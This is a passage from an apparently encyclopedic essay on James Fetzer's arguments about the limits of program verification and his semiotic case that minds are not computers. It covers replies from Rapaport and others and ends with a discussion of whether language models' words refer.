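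In February 1990 Fetzer told Martin that he had always accepted that verification could exist as a branch of applied mathematics, and gave page references to his 1988 article. The next day, in *Some Issues Lying Beneath a Recent Exchange of Views* (1990), he denied that formal proofs could conclusively guarantee a program's performance, and that they should be the only or even the principal way to judge whether software is reliable. He accepted that they give some evidence about performance and should be one method among several. Martin replied that he could disagree with "effectively none of it". Mark Ardis and David Gries, two of the ten, had also debated Fetzer at a computing conference that year and had declined to defend the thesis that verification should be the principal method. The two sides had traded insults for eighteen months, and their remaining disagreement was mostly about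 what the 1988 article had said.

### Proving the wrong thing

A proof can also fail to help because the specification is wrong, and Fetzer's critics saw this more clearly than he did. Barwise thought modelling the computer was easy compared with modelling its users and surroundings. He cited Brian Cantwell Smith's *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), which examines how computers depend on models of the world. In October 1960, for example, an American early-warning system reported a Soviet missile attack because its radar had picked up the rising moon. A proof that the system followed its rules would not have prevented the alarm, because the designers had not allowed for the moon.

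In *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, McCarthy (1989) borrowed a distinction from the philosophy of language between ordering someone to do something and getting him to do it. He imagined a program that controls landings at an airport. One specification might require the program not to clear a plane to land until the previous plane has left the runway. We can determine whether the program meets this specification from its text and the rules of the programming language. Another might require that the planes land safely. That depends on sensors, radios and whether pilots obey, so we could prove it only within a theory of how those things behave. McCarthy thought that any discussion that ignored this difference was bound to end in confusion.

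He also rejected the pessimism of Fetzer and of De Millo and colleagues, and predicted that many software contracts would one day require computer-aided verification. But he still described the goal of verification as eliminating the need to test programs on particular cases. In the same note he listed five things that could go wrong with a verified program: the machine, the manual that describes it, the compiler (which translates the program into machine instructions), the program that checks the proof, and the specification. Ruling out all five would seem to require some testing.

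In reply to Fetzer's list of claims on Usenet, Ralph Johnson, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, brought up a radiation machine that had killed patients, he believed by emitting too much power. He would have written the program so that a single routine turned on the beam, and only after checking that the power was below a safe limit. One could then prove that the program would never set a fatal dose. Nancy Leveson, another of the ten and an expert witness in two lawsuits over the accidents, corrected him. The machine, the Therac-25, had released the right radiation, but without the filter that should have weakened it before it reached the patient. If she was right, Johnson could have proved that his program met its specification and patients might still have died, because the specification covered the beam's power but not the filter.

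Peter Ladkin, who works on the safety of computer systems, thinks a two-line proof is enough to refute Fetzer. Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, starts from the fact that verifying a program means comparing it with a specification. If the specification is logically equivalent to "true", anything satisfies it, so a one-step proof shows that any real program meets it. Ladkin concludes that it is possible to verify a real program.

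This refutes the claim that nobody can verify a real program in any sense, but it doesn't refute Fetzer's claim about guaranteeing performance. A computer that catches fire also meets Ladkin's specification. We can prove without any evidence that a physical machine meets it because it allows the machine to do anything. To prove that a machine meets a specification that rules something out, such as a result of 256 where there should be 0, we need a premise about the hardware. Ladkin's other complaint, that Fetzer ignored specifications, is better. He points out that a dependable system also needs someone to check that its specification is right.

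### Where verification stands now

De Millo and colleagues' prediction that no real program would pass turned out to be false. In 2009 the developers of seL4, the core of a small operating system, announced a proof covering about 8,700 lines of code. The proof ran to some 200,000 lines, but nobody has to read them all to trust it, because a computer program called Isabelle checked each step. *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (Paulson 2025) lists what the developers still test. Lawrence Paulson, the Cambridge computer scientist who created Isabelle, got the list from Gerwin Klein, who worked on seL4. The developers test code that the proof assumes is correct, versions of the system that it doesn't cover, speed and timing, and how the system works with other software. They also test verified code to check that it does what they intended.

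This list fits Fetzer's argument well, since most of the tests concern the proof's assumptions or things it doesn't cover. But the proof has also been effective. Paulson mentions a study that found bugs in CompCert, a verified C compiler, but only in its unverified parts. He concludes that people don't seem to find bugs in verified code. He also writes on his website that verification is now practical and essential at Amazon, AMD, Intel, Microsoft and Nvidia.

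Paulson thinks that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who would give up testing altogether. That is about right, although McCarthy came close to doing so. Paulson is less convincing when he objects that E = mc² is a mathematical theorem with dramatic effects in the real world. Physicists can derive the equation from other assumptions, but they trust it because experiments support it, and Fetzer said the same about claims concerning computers. Paulson's best point is that testing leaves worse gaps than proof does. A motorist who test-drives a car can judge fairly well how it will manage a steep hill. Software that works well in tests might still fail under some arbitrary condition, like a car that drives beautifully but explodes if exactly 26 leaves blow underneath it.

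De Millo and Lipton have not changed their minds. In June 2021 they discussed their paper at an online event billed as a debate. The blog Computational Complexity reported in *I went to the "debate" about Program Verif and the Lipton-Demillo-Perlis paper* (2021) that both speakers and the moderator agreed with the paper. Ladkin, who disagrees with them about verification, reread it in 2019 and found its account of how mathematicians use proofs "pretty accurate".

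Interest in verification has grown again because AI systems now write so much code. Aktagon's *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* (2026) says this is partly because people often don't fully understand the code and need some other assurance that it is correct. It also reports a sharp rise in Google searches for formal verification over two years, though searches are weak evidence of use. A proof would help someone who can't follow the code if they understand the specification.

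### Computers in public policy and war

Fetzer took his argument to a wider audience in 1996 with *Computer Reliability and Public Policy*. He began with how much business, science, government and the military depended on computers, and paid particular attention to expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. One of his examples was MYCIN, which diagnosed bacterial infections and gave each conclusion a number to show how well the evidence supported it. An expert system can fail because the specialist was wrong, the specification is incomplete, or the program or chip is faulty.

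On Fetzer's view of propensities, the natural evidence for a system's reliability is how often it fails in repeated trials. He saw that such trials are impossible for some of the most important systems, and gave nuclear weapons and space shuttle launches as examples. By a standard calculation, we need about 30,000 consecutive trials without a failure to be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses. In 1990 he had suggested that we can run a system on the strength of proofs alone when mistakes do little harm, as in a video game, but not when they can kill, as in radiation therapy. This advice is sensible where testing is possible, but where it isn't, proofs become more valuable because there is so little other evidence.

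In 2010 Fetzer published an essay against armed drones. In an expanded version, *On the Ethical Conduct of Warfare* (2011), he repeated that the behaviour of a system of software and hardware is an empirical matter, and added that conditions in Iraq and Afghanistan made a drone's chances of success unpredictable. His moral argument was that we must treat people with respect and may not kill them without due process. He thought a machine can't meet these requirements because it has no mind and no idea of what a person is.

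Much of the essay is unreliable. Human crews flew Predator drones and decided when to fire, but Fetzer wrote as if the drones chose their own targets. He took from press reports a figure of 140 people killed for each intended target and treated everyone but the target as innocent, though independent counts of the strikes put civilian deaths far lower. He also relied on his false claims about 11 September to argue that the United States had no justification for fighting in these countries.

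His point about choosing targets is better, and applies to weapons that actually select their own. The difficulty is to kill all the intended targets and nobody else when the enemy wears no uniform and fights from no fixed territory. Either aim alone is easy, since a weapon can kill everyone in an area or no one. Fetzer asked how many wedding parties a drone would attack because their group behaviour matched the pattern it was programmed to hit, which it could do while working exactly as specified.

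## The argument that minds are not computers, and the replies to it

Fetzer made his main case against computationalism in *Artificial Intelligence: Its Scope and Limits* (1990). He started from a view that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI, put forward in 1976. They held that a physical symbol system, a machine that builds and transforms structures of symbols, has everything required for general intelligence, and that people are such machines too. Fetzer (1988), in *Signs and minds*, cited a textbook that called this idea "the heart of research in artificial intelligence".

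Newell and Simon held that, roughly, a symbol stands for an object if having the symbol lets a system affect the object or behave in a way that depends on the object. A file name stands for a file, for instance, because the computer can use it to open the file. Fetzer thought this account might work for digital computers but not for people. In his view, Newell and Simon's symbols were only marks, shapes that a machine can store and manipulate whether or not they mean anything to it.

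### Signs and their users

Fetzer took his alternative from Charles Peirce, the American philosopher who helped found the modern study of signs. For Peirce, a sign stands for something *for somebody*. A fox's footprint in the snow is a sign of a fox only to someone who can interpret it, such as a hunter.

Peirce sorted signs by how they are linked to what they stand for. An icon resembles its object, as a portrait resembles the sitter. An index is a cause or an effect of its object, as smoke is an effect of fire. A symbol, such as the word "fire", is linked to its object by habit or convention. Fetzer called these links grounding relations. He called anything that can use signs a semiotic system, and held that minds are such systems.

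In this theory, a mind doesn't require language. A dog that runs to the door at the sound of keys is using an index, so it has a mind, though a simpler one than a person's. Fetzer's test for a mind was whether something can make a mistake, because making a mistake means taking one thing for another.

### Whether marks mean anything to a machine

Fetzer condensed his case in the foreword to *Computers and Cognition* (2001). He called one of the arguments there the "static difference" between minds and computers. It goes roughly as follows:

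1. Computers manipulate marks on the basis of their shapes, sizes and relative locations.
2. These features affect what the computer does, but the marks don't stand for anything for the computer.
3. Minds work by using signs that do stand for things for them.
4. So computers are not semiotic systems, and they don't have minds.

The argument depends on the second half of premise 2. If a mark can stand for something for a machine, the machine is a sign user, and the rest of the argument gives no reason to deny that it has a mind.

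Fetzer supported this premise mainly with a pair of diagrams. In the first, a sign, its object and its user form a triangle. In the second, a program replaces the user, an input replaces the sign, and an output replaces the object. The second diagram has no side joining input and output, because nothing links them as smoke is linked to fire.

William Rapaport, a philosopher and computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, became Fetzer's most thorough critic. In *How minds can be computational systems*, Rapaport (1998) asked who had ever claimed that a computer's inputs stand for its outputs. His research group had built a program called Cassie, which reads stories in English and answers questions about them. The marks that Cassie works with are points in an internal network of concepts, not the input or output sentences, and the diagram omits these points.

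He also complained that Fetzer made important claims about marks without arguing for them. For example, Fetzer wrote that marks might be meaningful for a system's users but "are not therefore meaningful for use by that system itself". This is true, but it shows only that a machine doesn't automatically share its users' understanding. The machine might acquire its own understanding in some other way. Rapaport (2012), in *Semiotic Systems, Computers, and the Mind*, added that Fetzer needed to say that marks *could not* stand for anything for a computer, because saying that they *do not* describes only the computers we have.

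### What it takes to understand that the answer is 6

Rapaport's best example concerns the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest whole number that divides both exactly. Suppose a calculator, a student and a program each have to find it for 12 and 18.

The calculator divides 18 by 12, which leaves a remainder of 6, then divides 12 by 6, which leaves no remainder, and displays 6. The student can do the same, but she can also explain that 12 and 18 share the divisors 1, 2, 3 and 6, and that 6 is the largest. The program stores information about arithmetic, including what a divisor is, and can hold a conversation in English. If someone asks how it got 6, it gives the same explanation as the student.

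Rapaport agreed with Fetzer that the calculator understands nothing. But he asked why the student should have a grounding relation that the program lacks, when both can say the same things about what they are doing. He held that marks gain meaning from their relations to other marks, so that "6" means something to the program because of its links to "12", "18", "divisor" and many other marks.

The trouble with this view is that a Chinese dictionary written entirely in Chinese also relates every word to other words, and nobody could learn Chinese from it without already knowing some. Fetzer had made the same point in "Language and Mentality". Rapaport replied that explanation has to stop somewhere, and that we ultimately understand some set of marks just by getting used to it. He also argued that people are in the same position as machines. When someone sees a pink ice cube, neurons fire in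 her brain, and none of them is pink or cubic. A robot with a camera would also build an internal representation of the cube. Neither the person nor the robot can compare these representations with the cube itself, because each has access to the cube only through its own representations.

This does put the person and the robot in the same position, but only because the person has eyes and the robot has a camera. Rapaport was willing to limit his argument to computers connected to the outside world, so it does not depend on relations among marks alone.

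The connection can be simple for arithmetic. Albert Goldfain, who worked with Rapaport, described a program that generates a private mark for each number as it counts, such as "b4532" for one and "b182" for two. The program can do arithmetic with these marks, but a human user who doesn't know their order can't interpret them. This is nearly the reverse of Fetzer's picture, in which the marks have meaning for the user but not for the machine.

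So a program would have a good claim to understand the answer if it had counted out 12 eggs and 18 eggs, found that boxes of six were the largest that would pack both lots exactly, and could explain why. We wouldn't ask much more of the student. Fetzer's definition of a sign user doesn't require consciousness, so a lack of it wouldn't disqualify the program.

Another of Rapaport's arguments, which he credits to Lorenzo Incardona, proves too much. Incardona reasoned that an algorithm turns an input into an output much as a person's interpretation turns a sign into an idea, so anything that runs algorithms is a sign user. But the calculator also runs an algorithm, and if that makes it a sign user, then a thing can use signs without understanding anything.

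### Red lights again

In 2008 Fetzer returned to his example of the red light and argued that it couldn't stand for anything to a computer. Rapaport answered that it could, provided the computer used the rules of the road to drive and didn't just store them. His examples were the driverless vehicles that had competed in races organised by DARPA, the American defence research agency. Driverless taxis have since carried paying passengers through ordinary traffic in several American cities.

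This reply is especially awkward for Fetzer because he thinks understanding a red light is having a habit of stopping at it. A driverless taxi has a very reliable disposition to stop at red lights. Fetzer could say that a human driver's habit depends on much else about her. Fetzer (2011), in *Minds and Machines*, held that the effect of signs on behaviour depends on a person's existing motives, beliefs, ethics and abilities. But then he would need a separate argument that no machine can have motives or beliefs. He couldn't argue from the claim that signs mean nothing to machines, since that is what he was trying to establish.

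Piotr Konderak examined whether programs like Cassie could interpret signs because of their own knowledge and aims, and not just because a programmer had supplied the interpretation. He concluded that some could, and that Fetzer's requirements for a semiotic system were excessive. Peirce might have agreed, because although he defined a sign in 1908 partly by its effect "upon a person", he said he included those words only because he despaired of making his broader conception understood.

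### Dreams and rules of thumb

Fetzer's "dynamic difference" concerns how thoughts follow one another. Computers run algorithms, which he defined as procedures that always reach a correct answer in a finite number of steps. Dreams, daydreams and most ordinary thinking don't follow such procedures. A smile or a familiar scent can set off different trains of thought on different occasions. People also rely on heuristics, rules of thumb that usually work but sometimes fail. Fetzer concluded that minds are not computers.

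Rapaport replied that heuristics are themselves algorithms, though for a different problem. A chess program that doesn't always find the best move may still follow an exact procedure for finding the move that scores highest after looking some way ahead, and that move is usually good enough. Rapaport required only that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, could run the procedure.

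He was right that Fetzer's definition is too narrow for the purpose. It excludes much ordinary software, such as an airline's booking system, which isn't meant to finish. So something can fail to fit the definition and still be the work of a computer.

Fetzer argued that a dream is not an algorithm. Rapaport accepted that this might be so, but thought the issue was whether an algorithm could produce a dream. A painting isn't an algorithm, but Harold Cohen's program AARON produced paintings. This example doesn't show that a program could produce dreams, and Rapaport admitted that nobody knows what dreams are. He mentioned computational theories of dreaming without claiming they were correct, but Fetzer had not shown that they must fail.

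The smile and the scent are weaker evidence than Fetzer thought because, as Rapaport noted, two occasions that seem alike may differ in ways that matter. Fetzer should have recognized this, since his own theory of laws requires us to include every factor that affects an outcome. He also believed that some thoughts follow others only with a certain probability, but a program can allow for this by using random numbers to make choices.

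### Computable but not computed

Most importantly, Rapaport gave up the claim that thinking *is* computation and defended the weaker claim that it is *computable*, meaning that some set of algorithms could produce the same results. For example, we can compute the planets' orbits from Kepler's laws, even though the planets don't compute anything. Rapaport doubted that the same is true of brains, but accepted that Fetzer could be right about them.

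Rapaport's weaker claim is worth defending, but it is no longer the view Fetzer had attacked. Rapaport also concluded from it that if thinking is computable, any machine that carries out the right computations really thinks, whatever brains do. That conclusion needs a further premise, because the path of a storm may also be computable, yet a computer that calculates it doesn't produce any wind.

### Emotion, and whether simulating thought is thinking

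By 2008 Fetzer had added an "affective difference" to his list. He argued that emotions, attitudes and personal history influence how people move from one thought to another, but don't influence algorithms. He built this into his account of meaning, in which a word's meaning for someone depends partly on the examples she has met and how she feels about them. For example, "dog" means something different to a person who has been bitten by one.

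Rapaport offered a counterexample from his own work, a program he wrote with Karen Ehrlich that works out the meaning of an unfamiliar word from the surrounding text and the program's existing beliefs. Two copies with different beliefs can arrive at different meanings for the same word. These beliefs can include attitudes and events from a particular past, so such things do affect what the program does. Other researchers have built computer models of emotion.

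This refutes the premise as Fetzer stated it, because he wrote about what affects a process, but it doesn't show that a program feels anything. A program might store a number labelled "fear" and become more cautious as the number rises without being afraid. Fetzer would have done better to make the argument about feeling, but then he would have needed a theory of what feeling requires.

Fetzer's claim that simulating thought is not thinking is a reply of sorts. He distinguished three relations between systems. One system *simulates* another if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs. It *replicates* the other if it also does so by the same or similar processes, and *emulates* it if it is also made of the same kind of stuff. He argued that programmers can keep improving a simulation of human behaviour without making it think.

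Rapaport answered that whether a simulation is the real thing depends on what is simulated. A simulated hurricane doesn't get anyone wet, but a computer that simulates adding 2 and 3 has added them, and a computer that simulates answering a question has answered it. He classed thinking with addition because both process information. His argument from computability needed this extra premise, which is plausible for reasoning but much less obvious for pain. Pelczar goes further than most in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, arguing that a system with inputs and outputs organised like those of a human brain would be conscious and intelligent whatever went on inside it.

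Fetzer's claim about simulation isn't an independent argument. It assumes that the static, dynamic and affective differences prevent machines from thinking, so it can be no stronger than the case for that assumption.

Fetzer took a more extreme position in *Thinking and computing* (1997), where he held that computers apart from their users cannot even compute, properly speaking. On this view, computing is something people do with the help of machines. The position is consistent, but if computers don't compute, one can't show that they lack minds by contrasting thinking with the computing they do.

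### How reviewers received the books

The *SIGART Bulletin*, the newsletter of an AI group within the main American computing society, published a *Book review* of Fetzer's 1990 book. The reviewer, evidently the British computer scientist Harold Thimbleby, found the argument straightforward but the text inaccessible to beginners and at times deliberately abstract. Fetzer's *Curriculum Vitae for Computer Science, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Science* lists a two-page reply to Thimbleby, "What Reviewers Should and Should Not Do", in the same newsletter in January 1992.

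Valdemar Setzer, a computer scientist at the University of São Paulo, received the 2001 collection more warmly. In *People Are Not Machines*, Setzer (2001) called it excellent, though he too thought it beyond the general public. He regretted that Fetzer had left out intuition and creativity, and offered chess as evidence for intuition. Garry Kasparov lost a 1997 match to IBM's computer Deep Blue but still took points from it, even though, according to Setzer, the computer could examine 36 billion moves in three minutes and Kasparov perhaps 200. Setzer suggested that Kasparov might not have been computing at all.

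Chess programs soon became far stronger than any human player, so this argument now looks weak. It was also risky for anyone on Fetzer's side to use, because it relies on playing strength as evidence of what kind of thing the player is.

### Intelligence without a mind

Fetzer's 1997 conference paper "Intelligence vs. Mentality: Important but Independent Concepts" separates the question of whether something is intelligent from the question of whether it has a mind. His theory of signs supports this distinction because it makes having a mind depend on using signs, which a creature can do without being clever. A machine might also do difficult things well without using signs.

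The distinction matters for how we interpret the achievements of language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, which learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. A mathematics test measures a model's intelligence, because it checks whether the answers are right. It doesn't show whether the numbers in the problem stood for anything for the model, just as the calculator's correct answer of 6 didn't show whether it understood divisors. By the same reasoning, bad results wouldn't show that a model has no mind, since dogs have minds and do badly at mathematics.

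Fetzer's position also makes it hard to tell whether a machine has a mind. He denied that passing even the strictest version of the Turing test, which requires a machine to be physically indistinguishable from a person, would guarantee a mind. If no performance can count in a machine's favour, we need some other kind of evidence, and his own test doesn't provide it. A model that cites a court case that never took place has got something wrong, but we can't tell whether it made a *mistake* in his sense unless we already know whether the citation stood for a case for the model.

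### Whether words mean anything to a language model

Of Fetzer's three differences, the static one bears most directly on language models. They usually choose each word partly at random, they can ramble like a daydreamer, and earlier parts of a conversation affect what they write. But Fetzer could still say that they only manipulate marks. A model represents each word or piece of a word as a long list of numbers, which training has adjusted so that words with similar uses tend to have similar lists.

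This is close to Rapaport's picture of marks that get their meaning from other marks. But a model trained only on text has no senses, so it doesn't meet the condition he added. Many current models also take in images, and some control robots, so they come closer to meeting it.

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued in "Do Language Models' Words Refer?" (2024) that a model may not need senses for its words to refer. Most people who use the name "Aristotle" are connected to him only through a long chain of other people's words, yet they refer to him. A model's training text belongs to the same chain, so perhaps its words refer too. They would then be linked to the world by convention, one of the three links Fetzer recognised. But Fetzer asked whether words stand for something for their user. The words in a printed encyclopedia also refer to Aristotle, and nobody thinks they stand for him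 *for the encyclopedia*.

An experiment on the inner workings of a model comes nearer to answering it. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello, without giving it a picture or description of the board. They could then read the position of the discs from the model's internal activity. When they changed that activity to match a board with one disc flipped, the model's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board.

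So the model contained something that corresponded to the board square by square, and it used this to choose moves. That is quite like an icon in Fetzer's sense, with the model as its user. Fetzer could answer that only the researchers see the correspondence, but the model's moves depended on it whether or not anyone was looking. The result concerns a board of 64 squares and a few simple rules, and showing anything similar for a word like "fire" would be much harder.
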